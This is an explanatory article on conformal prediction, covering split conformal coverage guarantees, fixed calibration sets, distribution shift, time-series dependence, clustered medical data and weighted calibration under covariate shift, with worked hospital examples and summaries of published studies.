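# Conformal Prediction Coverage Under Changing, Adaptively Collected Data and in Hazardous Subgroups

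## What conformal prediction guarantees, and on what condition

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's prediction into a set of possible answers. The user picks a probability, say 90%, and the method builds a set that contains the correct answer with at least that probability. When the model predicts a number, such as a river level, the set is usually an interval. When it predicts a label, the set is a list of labels, such as two tissue types that a microscope image might show. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to work that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began in the late 1990s.

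Conformal prediction requires almost nothing of the model. Even if a neural network is badly wrong, its prediction sets will still contain the truth as often as promised, though they will be large. But the data must be exchangeable, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. The promised probability is also an average over cases, so the sets can miss the truth much more often for a particular kind of case. These limits start to matter when the data drift, when a model chooses its own data, or when a small group of cases accounts for most of the danger.

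### The algorithm

Most users run a version called split conformal prediction, which has five steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the absolute error.
3. Take n labelled cases that the model did not train on (the calibration set) and compute the score of the true answer in each.
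4. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the miscoverage level, the share of misses the user accepts, and 1 − α is the target coverage. The brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score is no larger than the threshold. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts length of stay in days, and records of 99 past patients that were not used to train it. With α = 0.10, the formula gives 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the staff sort the model's 99 absolute errors and take the 90th smallest, say 2.5 days. If the model predicts 6 days for a new patient, the prediction set runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

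The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new patient along with the calibration cases. This moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranked scores, but that can matter a lot when there are few cases. With 8 calibration cases, the formula calls for the 9th smallest score. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

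For classifiers, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability the model gave the true label as the score. If the score threshold is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

The coverage guarantee holds whatever score is used, but the score has a large effect on how useful the sets are. Plain absolute errors give every patient an interval of the same width, even if stays are far harder to predict for some patients than for others. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise for that kind of patient gives wider intervals where the estimate is high. Another popular score, conformalized quantile regression, starts from an estimated lower and upper limit for each case and moves both limits outward or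 inward by the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score made of random noise gives valid coverage. The sets then contain random labels, just enough to reach the target coverage, and are uninformative.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof uses the ranks of the scores. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true answer, which is still unknown. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and assume that k ≤ n and, for now, that no two scores tie.

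The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the threshold, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new score is as likely to hold one rank as any other, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1). Adding up the lowest k ranks gives

P(prediction set contains the true answer) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1).

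Rounding up can only raise the numerator, and by less than 1. Hence

1 − α ≤ P(prediction set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

For the hospital with 99 calibration patients, the probability is exactly 90/100. With 100 patients, it would be 91/101, or 90.1%. If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound increases by the probability that the new score ties with some other score.

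The argument uses exchangeability only to establish that all ranks are equally likely. The rest is counting, and no step depends on the model's accuracy, the shape of the distribution or the size of n.

The guarantee depends on a scoring rule that was final before anyone looked at the calibration set. Reusing the training data for calibration breaks this condition, because a model's errors on cases it has already learned from tend to be too small, which makes the threshold too low. The guarantee also no longer applies if someone compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the lower error, and calibrates it on the same cases, a subtler mistake that Angelopoulos and colleagues include among their exercises. The training data can come from almost anywhere, since only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable once the model is fixed. A hospital can therefore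 calibrate a model on its own patients even if the model was trained on patients in another country, and the guarantee still holds, though the intervals may be wide.

The same algorithm also works as a hypothesis test. The p-value for a candidate answer is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's, plus one, divided by n + 1. It tests the hypothesis that the new case, with this answer filled in, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The prediction set keeps every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. In the hospital example, a candidate stay of 9 days would mean an error of 3 days, which is larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. At most 9 of the 99 calibration errors are that large, so the p-value is at most (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10 and the set excludes the candidate.

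### Exchangeable and non-exchangeable sequences

A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. The familiar example is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, meaning independent draws from a single distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker condition because it allows the draws to depend on one another.

A bag holds 100 slips of paper, marked with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10.0 days. If we draw all the slips one by one without replacement, the draws are dependent, because no slip can be drawn twice. But every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. The first 99 slips serve as calibration data and the last as the new case. The last slip is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 90%.

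If the same hundred slips are laid out in increasing order, as might happen when a model gets steadily worse over time, the first 99 run from 0.1 to 9.9 and the last is always 10.0. The 90th smallest is 9.0, so the prediction set misses every time. Coverage falls from 90% to zero with the same numbers because the last slip is now always the largest error. Real data mostly fall somewhere between shuffled and sorted order, and any shift between calibration and use breaks the proof's assumption that the last error is equally likely to have any rank.

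### Four kinds of coverage

"Coverage" can mean several things, and a method can provide one without the others. In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether each of ten patients will stay stable or deteriorate, and the target coverage is 80%.

| Day | Ward | Age | True outcome | Prediction set | Truth in set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | under 65 | stable | stable | yes |
| 2 | B | 65 or over | stable | stable | yes |
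| 3 | A | 65 or over | deteriorates | stable, deteriorates | yes |
| 4 | B | under 65 | stable | stable | yes |
| 5 | A | under 65 | stable | stable | yes |
| 6 | B | under 65 | stable | stable, deteriorates | yes |
| 7 | A | under 65 | stable | stable | yes |
| 8 | B | under 65 | stable | stable | yes |
| 9 | A | 65 or over | deteriorates | stable | no |
| 10 | B | 65 or over | deteriorates | stable | no |

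Marginal coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, averaged over all cases and all calibration sets. It is the quantity in the proof above. The table's estimate of it is 8 out of 10, right on target. (Ten patients give a very rough estimate of a probability, of course. The point is which patients go into the count.)

Group-conditional coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth, given that the case belongs to group g. The sets meet the 80% target in both wards, covering 4 of 5 patients in each. When the same patients are grouped by age, the sets cover all 6 younger patients but miss the target for older patients, covering only 2 of 4. The coverage gap, meaning target coverage minus actual coverage, is 30 percentage points for the older group. Whether group-conditional coverage holds therefore depends on which groups are checked.

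Class-conditional coverage counts only the cases whose true label is a given class. The sets cover all seven patients who stayed stable but only one of the three who deteriorated, so coverage in the class that matters most is about 47 points below the overall 80%. Grouping by class differs in practice from grouping by age because staff know a patient's age when they make the prediction but learn the true class only afterwards.

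Long-run coverage is the share of past time steps at which the set contained the truth. It is calculated from one observed sequence and requires no probability model. Long-run coverage is 100% after day 8 and 80% after day 10, which is still on target even though the sets on days 9 and 10 both missed.

The theorem behind split conformal prediction promises the marginal kind only, so a valid average can hide a failing group.

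### One fixed calibration set

The coverage guarantee averages over random draws of the calibration set as well as of the new patient, as though the hospital collected 99 fresh calibration patients before every prediction. In practice, the hospital collects them once, so its threshold may be a little too low or too high, and it stays that way for every later patient.

For i.i.d. data without ties, the effect can be described exactly. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. Once the hospital has fixed a threshold t, its coverage over all future patients is F(t). Applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the hospital's coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This coverage has mean k/(n+1), the marginal coverage from before, and standard deviation of about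 √(α(1−α)/(n+2)).

For a 90% target the Beta law gives the following.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | below 0.001% |

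Mean coverage hardly changes from row to row, because the guarantee applies to the mean and holds for a calibration set of any size. The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb, since coverage then typically falls between 88% and 92%.

The Beta law for coverage given a particular calibration set requires i.i.d. data; exchangeability alone is not enough. In the bag example, once 99 of the 100 slips have been drawn as the calibration set, the last slip is already determined, so coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%. Average coverage over all shuffles is still 90%.

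Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to how researchers present the marginal guarantee to clinicians. A clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then treats many patients, so it needs coverage with its own calibration set, which the marginal guarantee does not ensure. People often recommend conformal prediction for medicine, where data are scarce, because it works with calibration sets of any size. Kladny and colleagues fear that clinicians will therefore trust calibration sets that are too small, and that patients will be harmed.

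To show the size of the problem, they trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue to distinguish nine tissue types. They then calibrated it repeatedly on small, separate batches of the remaining images and measured the resulting coverage on held-out data. The target was 90%. Average coverage across batches exceeded the target, as the theory requires, but with batches of 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With batches of 200, almost none did.

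The Beta law already describes this uncertainty. With 10 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage falls below 85% only if all ten uniform draws fall below 0.85. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%, close to the 19% in the experiment. The tissue-image results therefore match the theory for a fixed calibration set and are hard to read as a failure of conformal prediction. They are better evidence that mean coverage should be reported with its spread. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise treats the coverage a user actually gets as one draw from the Beta law and notes that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of that law. It also warns that coverage need not follow the Beta law under distribution shift or dependence.

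Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees exist for a fixed calibration set, but object that these are informative only when the set is very large. That seems overstated. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to run split conformal prediction at a slightly stricter level, so that a single calibration set delivers the target coverage with a chosen confidence. Suppose a clinic wants at least 90% coverage with 90% confidence. By the Beta law, with 1,000 calibration cases it would use the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st, which makes its prediction sets only slightly larger. With 100 cases it would use the 95th instead of the 91st, and its sets would be noticeably larger. With fewer than 22 cases no finite threshold is enough, because even the largest score gives less than 90% coverage more than 10% of the time. A few hundred cases should therefore be enough for a useful guarantee,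 but a clinic may not be able to collect that many for a rare disease, and there the objection holds. A clinic would also need fresh labelled patients to find out whether its calibration set was an unlucky draw that gives coverage below the target.

A guarantee for a fixed calibration set is also easy to misread. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) reports that engineers have used it to certify that a control system is safe. They scored each simulated run 1 if it ended in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, calibrated on those scores, and read the result as an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run.

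A small example shows why it is a mistake to treat a coverage guarantee as a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. Suppose that probability is 60%, unsafe runs score 1 and safe runs score 0, and the threshold is the smaller score from two calibration runs. A theorem Vovk proved in 2012 then guarantees coverage of at least 50% with at least 25% confidence. If both runs are unsafe, which has probability 36%, the threshold is 1, the prediction set contains both outcomes, and coverage is 100%. Otherwise the threshold is 0, the set contains only "safe", and coverage is 40%. The guarantee holds because 36% is more than 25%, but coverage reaches 50% only when the set rules nothing out. An engineer who sees the set "safe" and concludes that unsafe runs have a probability of at most 50% will be wrong every time. Coppola and Mazo recommend a classical confidence interval for a proportion, such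 as the Clopper–Pearson interval, for estimating how often a system ends up in an unsafe state.

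## How shifted or dependent data reduce coverage

The threshold t comes from old data and the true answer's score from a new case, so after a shift the two may no longer match. If G(s) is the probability that a score in deployment is at most s, then

coverage after the shift = G(t).

Let F and G be the cumulative distributions of scores at calibration time and after the shift, and let t be the score threshold for inclusion in the prediction set. If exactly 90% of calibration scores lie at or below t, coverage falls short of 90% by F(t) − G(t). Even a large shift in the data leaves coverage unchanged if it moves no scores across t, but a small shift can reduce coverage substantially if many scores lie just below t.

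Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which larger errors are increasingly rare. If the average error is θ, then F(s) = 1 − e^(−s/θ). Setting this to 0.9 gives t = θ ln 10, or about 2.3 times the average error, so the hospital's threshold of 2.5 days corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 days. If the average error becomes c times as large and the hospital keeps its old threshold, coverage is 1 − 0.1^(1/c).

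| Average error, relative to calibration | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| half | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| unchanged | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1.1 times | 87.7% | 98.5% |
| 1.5 times | 78.5% | 95.4% |
| double | 68.4% | 90.0% |
| triple | 53.6% | 78.5% |

Doubling the size of the errors lowers coverage by 22 percentage points, while halving it raises coverage by only 9. A hospital whose errors doubled for half the year and halved for the other half would therefore average 84% coverage instead of the targeted 90%. A stricter target does not protect against the shift. When the errors double, a hospital with a 90% target has about three times as many misses as planned, and one with a 99% target has ten times as many.

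### What can change

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the hospital's prediction sets cover 95% of routine patients and 70% of complex ones. If 80% of patients are routine, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the hospital takes over a specialist ward and half its patients are now complex, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even though coverage for each kind of patient is unchanged.

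Label shift changes how often each true label occurs, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. In the ten-patient example, the sets covered every patient who stayed stable but only one in three who deteriorated. If those were the true rates and the share of deteriorating patients rose from 30% to 60%, coverage would fall from 80% to 60%. With either kind of shift, someone who knows exactly how the mix has changed can correct for it by weighting the calibration cases by likelihood ratios.

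The relation between input and outcome can change too. If the hospital starts a home-care programme and sends patients home a day earlier, a patient with the same record now has a shorter stay. The incoming records look the same as before, so nobody can detect the change until the patients' actual lengths of stay are known.

Finally, the model that produces the scores can change while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. This happens routinely with language models. Operators store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization), or adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more extreme when low and more even when high. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested calibrating under one setup and deploying under another. They ran eight language models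 on four tasks with fixed lists of answers, using all 12 combinations of three precisions and four temperatures. The table gives coverage, averaged over the eight models, when the deployed model runs at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5. The target was 90%.

| Task | Calibrated under the same setup | Mean over the 11 other setups | Worst of the 11 other setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
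| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth task, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few percentage points of the target. Averages across models hide large differences between them. On DBpedia-14, for example, mean coverage under the wrong setups was 79.5% for one model and 94.6% for another.

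Changing the temperature alone can lower coverage. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 20% at temperature 1. That probability rises to 33% at temperature 2 and falls to 6% at temperature 0.5. If the score is one minus the probability, the right answer scores 0.67 at temperature 2 and 0.94 at temperature 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 includes it in the prediction set at the higher temperature but excludes it at the lower one. When the model favours the right answer, lowering the temperature reduces that answer's score instead. Lowering the temperature should therefore reduce coverage most on tasks where the model is often wrong, and may even raise it where the model is nearly always right. That would fit the large coverage losses on MMLU-Pro, but Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts when a change of setup will lower or raise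 coverage.

Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 setups hardly improved coverage, which was 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. Using the largest of the 12 separate thresholds restored coverage almost everywhere, but it produced larger sets and protects only against setups the operator included. All eight models have at most about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large commercial systems is unknown. An operator who knows the new setup and has labelled cases can restore coverage simply by rerunning the model on those cases and recalculating the threshold.

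### A bound for shifts that nobody can describe exactly

Usually nobody knows how the data have changed. For this situation, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on how much coverage can fall. The limit measures departures from exchangeability by swapping the i-th calibration case with the test case and comparing the joint distribution of the ordered calibration and test scores before and after. The total variation distance between these two distributions, dᵢ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

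The user may also give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores, where the test case has weight 1 and counts as an infinite score. The theorem says

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If all weights equal 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the possible loss is roughly the average of the dᵢ.

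The proof extends the counting argument for exchangeable data. Among all n + 1 scores, those above the weighted 90% quantile hold at most 10% of the total weight. So if we pick a position at random, with probability equal to its weight, its score is one of these high scores at most 10% of the time. We then swap the test case into that position. If the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, the test score is also too high at most 10% of the time. If the swap changes the distribution, the probability of finding a high score in position i can rise by at most dᵢ, and averaging this increase over the randomly picked position gives the penalty.

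For the exponential errors, the total variation distance between the old distribution and one with doubled errors is 0.25. When cases are independent, a swap affects two positions, so the distance is at most 2 × 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.44. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage of at least about 46%, while actual coverage is 68%. The guarantee is the same if the errors halve, although actual coverage then rises to 99%, because total variation distance does not depend on the direction of the change. Barber and colleagues note that coverage tends to fall if outcomes become noisier over time and rise if they become less noisy, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

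The weights help when data drift because they reduce the influence of the oldest cases, which usually differ most from the test case. Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration cases, and the distribution moves away from the test case by at most 0.0001 in total variation for each step back in time. With equal weights, the bound limits the coverage loss to 10 percentage points. If each weight is instead 0.99 times the next more recent one, the limit is 2 points. For drift of at most ε per step and a decay factor of ρ, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). The bound offers little protection just after an abrupt change. A change k steps ago lowers coverage by at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

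Discounting old cases also loses information. With ρ = 0.99, the threshold is about as precise as one from 200 equally weighted cases, however long the record is. If the target is 90% and ρ is 0.9 or lower, the finite scores hold less than 90% of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite, as it is with too few calibration cases.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 morning readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. They used a version of conformal prediction that refits the model for each candidate value instead of splitting the data. Standard conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%, and coverage fell furthest in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the readings, the standard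 method had 89.9% coverage. This is good evidence that the order of the data caused the shortfall, because shuffling changed only the order.

The bound is much harder to calculate for a real deployment. The distances dᵢ compare joint distributions of n + 1 scores, but the user has only one sequence, with the last score still missing, and can't estimate the distances from it without assumptions about how the data change. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, which seems right, but they leave open whether a user can tell from the data if the remaining gap is small. The theorem therefore explains why mild departures from exchangeability reduce coverage only slightly, but a hospital can't use it to certify 85% coverage for next month.

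### Why the same shift can hurt one model and spare another

The distances in the theorem are between scores, and they can differ greatly from distances between the raw data. If a hospital starts admitting patients from new postcodes, the inputs shift, but the scores don't necessarily shift if the model ignores postcodes. A model that relies heavily on postcodes could fail badly on the same patients.

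Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found a contrast of this kind in supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. The eight classification tasks used the same data set and months, but each had a different field to predict. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested on later records. Target coverage was 90%, and the figures are means over 50 training runs with different random seeds.

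| Field to predict | Number of classes | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
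| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Every task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so unlucky calibration sets cannot explain the coverage losses. The sales-group model was already below target before the test period. Lee calibrated it on the first half of the February–July records and checked coverage on the second half, by which time the data may already have shifted. Lee attributes the shortfall to the large number of classes, but that explanation is less likely because the marginal guarantee holds for any number of classes.

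For shipping condition and sales group, the models relied most on the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test period. For sales office, the most important input was the sales organisation, whose values overlapped by 61%. The worst models also became more confident as they failed, so their prediction sets shrank while coverage fell sharply. This would have misled a user who took small sets as a sign of reliability.

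Three standard statistics for detecting shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but their rank correlation with the drop in coverage was at most 0.19. This is weak evidence that the statistics fail to track coverage loss, because with only eight tasks a rough 95% interval around that figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Stronger evidence is that they flagged both the sales-office task, which lost almost no coverage, and the payment-terms task, which lost 77 points. The reported confidence interval for payment terms also implies that coverage varied between training runs on the same records, with a standard deviation of roughly 27 points.

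Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of a model's total feature importance that comes from its most important input. This share's rank correlation with the drop was 0.83 on these eight tasks and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43), and the proposed 40% cut-off misclassified the sales-office model.

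It is less clear how much of the coverage loss the pandemic caused. Document numbers change all the time, so a model that depends on them would probably deteriorate in any later period. Lee ran the same analysis on records from 2018 and 2019 and found drops between 6 and 143 times smaller, which suggests that the pandemic mattered, but those models also had a different training window. The study is observational, and all eight tasks come from one data set. In 2023, Kevin Kasa and Graham Taylor had already tested many image classifiers on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that substantial losses of coverage were common.

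### Dependence without shift

Coverage can fall even if the data distribution doesn't shift. In a stationary time series, the errors have the same distribution at every time, but neighbouring errors may resemble one another. For example, a river forecast that is too low today will probably be too low tomorrow. Such a series is not exchangeable, because shuffling it would disrupt the dependence between neighbouring errors.

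The swap bound is of little use here. Swapping today's river level with one from last spring will make both values stand out from those around them. The distance dᵢ can then be close to 1, so the bound guarantees almost no coverage, even where the standard method works well.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, replaced exchangeability with a condition called mixing, which requires events far apart in time to be nearly independent. They showed that

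coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_test.

The first two penalties, ε_cal and δ_cal, concern the calibration set. The share of calibration scores below a given level is within ε_cal of the true probability, except with probability δ_cal. The third, ε_test, accounts for any remaining dependence between the test case and the training data. All three are small if the calibration period is long compared with the time it takes for the series' dependence on its past values to fade. The result holds however poor the model is, as in the exchangeable case.

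This penalty shrinks only with the square root of the length of the calibration period, and simulations suggest that it is too pessimistic. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated errors that were running sums of random shocks, so that each error shared shocks with its recent neighbours. Coverage always fell below 90%, but the loss looked proportional to the length of the dependence divided by the number of calibration cases. They then proved a bound of this form. For a model trained on separate data that uses no past observations as inputs, the loss is at most

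τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ. Here β(τ) measures how far the past and the future, separated by τ steps, are from independent, again as a total variation distance. A short gap leaves more dependence in the second term and a long gap increases the first, so the best bound comes from the τ that makes the sum smallest.

The proof moves whole blocks of the series instead of single points, so most neighbouring points stay together. It also deletes τ scores between the blocks to make the blocks nearly independent. Deleting τ of the n + 1 scores can shift the ranks only slightly, and this shift accounts for the first term.

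If dependence disappears completely after 20 steps, the newer bound limits the coverage loss to 2 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases. The older square-root rate would give around 14 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With only 100 calibration cases, even the newer bound allows a loss of 20 points. This bound cannot be improved much in general, because Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary series whose coverage loss at a 90% target is almost a quarter of what the bound allows.

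Two common practices add to the penalty. If the calibration period starts right after the training period, the first calibration errors may be unusually small because the model has just learned from very similar data. If the model uses the last few observations as inputs, neighbouring scores share data and are dependent even when the observations are exchangeable. Both effects fade as the calibration set grows, but β(τ) is a property of the process, and a user cannot determine it from one series without further assumptions. As with drift, the theory explains why the standard method often works but does little to help prove that it works for a particular river.

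Average coverage also does not reflect when the misses happen. If errors are persistent, a 10% miss rate over a year can come from about five consecutive weeks of misses.

### Many cases from few sources

Medical data often come in clusters, such as many images from one patient. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) calibrated a malaria detector for cheap portable microscopes on 3,605 cells from only 30 patient slides. Cells on one slide share staining and lighting, so if the detector misreads one, it is more likely to misread the others.

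Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cells per slide and ρ is now the correlation between two cells on the same slide. Dividing the number of cells by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 120 cells per slide and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,605 cells carry as much information as about 280 independent cells. With a correlation of 1, they carry as much as 30. He and colleagues do not estimate the correlation for their slides.

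One study tested how the treatment of cells from the same slide affects a 95%-confidence upper limit on a detector's error rate on degraded images, using 200 different splits of the slides between calibration and testing. Treating cells as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, which held in only 40 of the 200 splits (20%). Treating each slide as one observation gave a limit of 25.2%, which held in all 200. To show that restoring degraded images helps, the limit had to fall below 23.9%, the error rate without restoration. Only the cell-level limit did, so the evidence that restoration helps depended on treating cells as independent.

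The 20% figure concerns a limit on the error rate, not conformal coverage. As an extreme example of how clustering affects a conformal threshold, suppose there are 30 slides with 120 cells each, all cells on a slide have the same score, and the target coverage is 95%. The usual formula sets the threshold at the 3,421st smallest of the 3,600 cell scores, which belongs to the slide with the 29th lowest score. A new slide's score falls at or below this threshold with probability 29/31, or 93.5%, so average coverage is only 1.5 points below the target. The larger effect is that coverage varies more from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 points for 3,600 independent cells.

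Measurements on real slides show the same pattern in a milder form. He and colleagues also calibrated a cell-level conformal threshold for deciding when the device should refer a cell to an expert. Coverage averaged 95.0%, matching the target. It fell below the target in 98 of the 200 re-splits, about the half expected with independent data. But it ranged from 93.2% to 96.5%, wider than the roughly 94% to 96% expected from a similar number of independent cells, which is a sign of clustering.

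All 200 re-splits reuse the same small pool of slides, so they provide little evidence about slides from another clinic, and the slide-level limit's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. He and colleagues calculate that, at the error rate they observed, they would need 38 independent slides to certify that restoration helps. Photographing more cells on their existing 30 slides would not be enough.

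## Reweighting calibration data when the shift is known

When the hospital took over the specialist ward, coverage fell to 82.5% because its calibration set held too few complex patients. If the hospital knows the new mix of patients, it can correct this by giving each complex patient in the calibration set more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, derived the weights and proved that they restore the target coverage.

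### The weighted threshold

Let w(x) be the density of input x in deployment divided by its density in calibration. For example, an input twice as common in deployment as in calibration has w(x) = 2. Weighted conformal prediction changes the calibration step in three ways.

1. Each calibration score gets the weight w(Xᵢ) of its input.
2. The new case gets its own weight w(x). Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.
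3. The threshold is the smallest score with at least a share 1 − α of the total weight at or below it.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so a user can leave w unscaled.

Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration patients, 80 routine and 20 complex, and half of its new patients are complex. Each routine patient gets weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each complex patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so these weights sum to 100. A new complex patient adds 2.5, which brings the total to 102.5. At most 10% of this weight, or 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The table shows the running total of the weights, starting from the largest error.

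| Error in days | Patient | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | new, complex | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.1 | complex | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5.0 | complex | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4.2 | complex | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 3.9 | routine | 0.625 | 10.625 |
| 3.4 | complex | 2.5 | 13.125 |

The running total first passes 10.25 at an error of 3.9 days, which becomes the threshold. A new routine patient adds a weight of only 0.625 at infinity, and the same procedure then gives a threshold of 3.4 days. Without weights, the threshold for every patient would be the tenth largest error, say 2.6 days. The 90% guarantee is an average over the new mix of patients, so coverage for complex patients alone can still be below 90%.

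The proof adapts the ranking argument for exchangeable data. Suppose we pool the calibration cases and the new case without knowing which one is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. After a covariate shift, the probability density of the arrangement with case i as the new one is the product of every pooled case's density under the calibration distribution, times w(Xᵢ). The product is the same for every i, so the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to its weight, w(Xᵢ). The cases above the weighted threshold hold at most 10% of the weight, so the new case is among them at most 10% of the time.

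Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the true weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split.

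### Effective sample size and unfamiliar cases

The extra variation arises because a few heavy cases now decide where the threshold falls. A common rule of thumb measures the loss by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The hospital's effective sample size is 100²/156.25 = 64, so its threshold is about as precise as one computed from 64 unweighted patients. If only one of the 100 patients had been complex, that patient's weight would be 50 and the effective sample size would be about 4.

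In that second hospital, a new complex patient would also contribute 50 of a total weight of 150, which would put a third of the weight at infinity. A 90% target allows at most a tenth there, so the threshold would be infinite and the prediction set would contain every possible length of stay. At this target, the same happens whenever the new case weighs more than a ninth of all the calibration cases combined.

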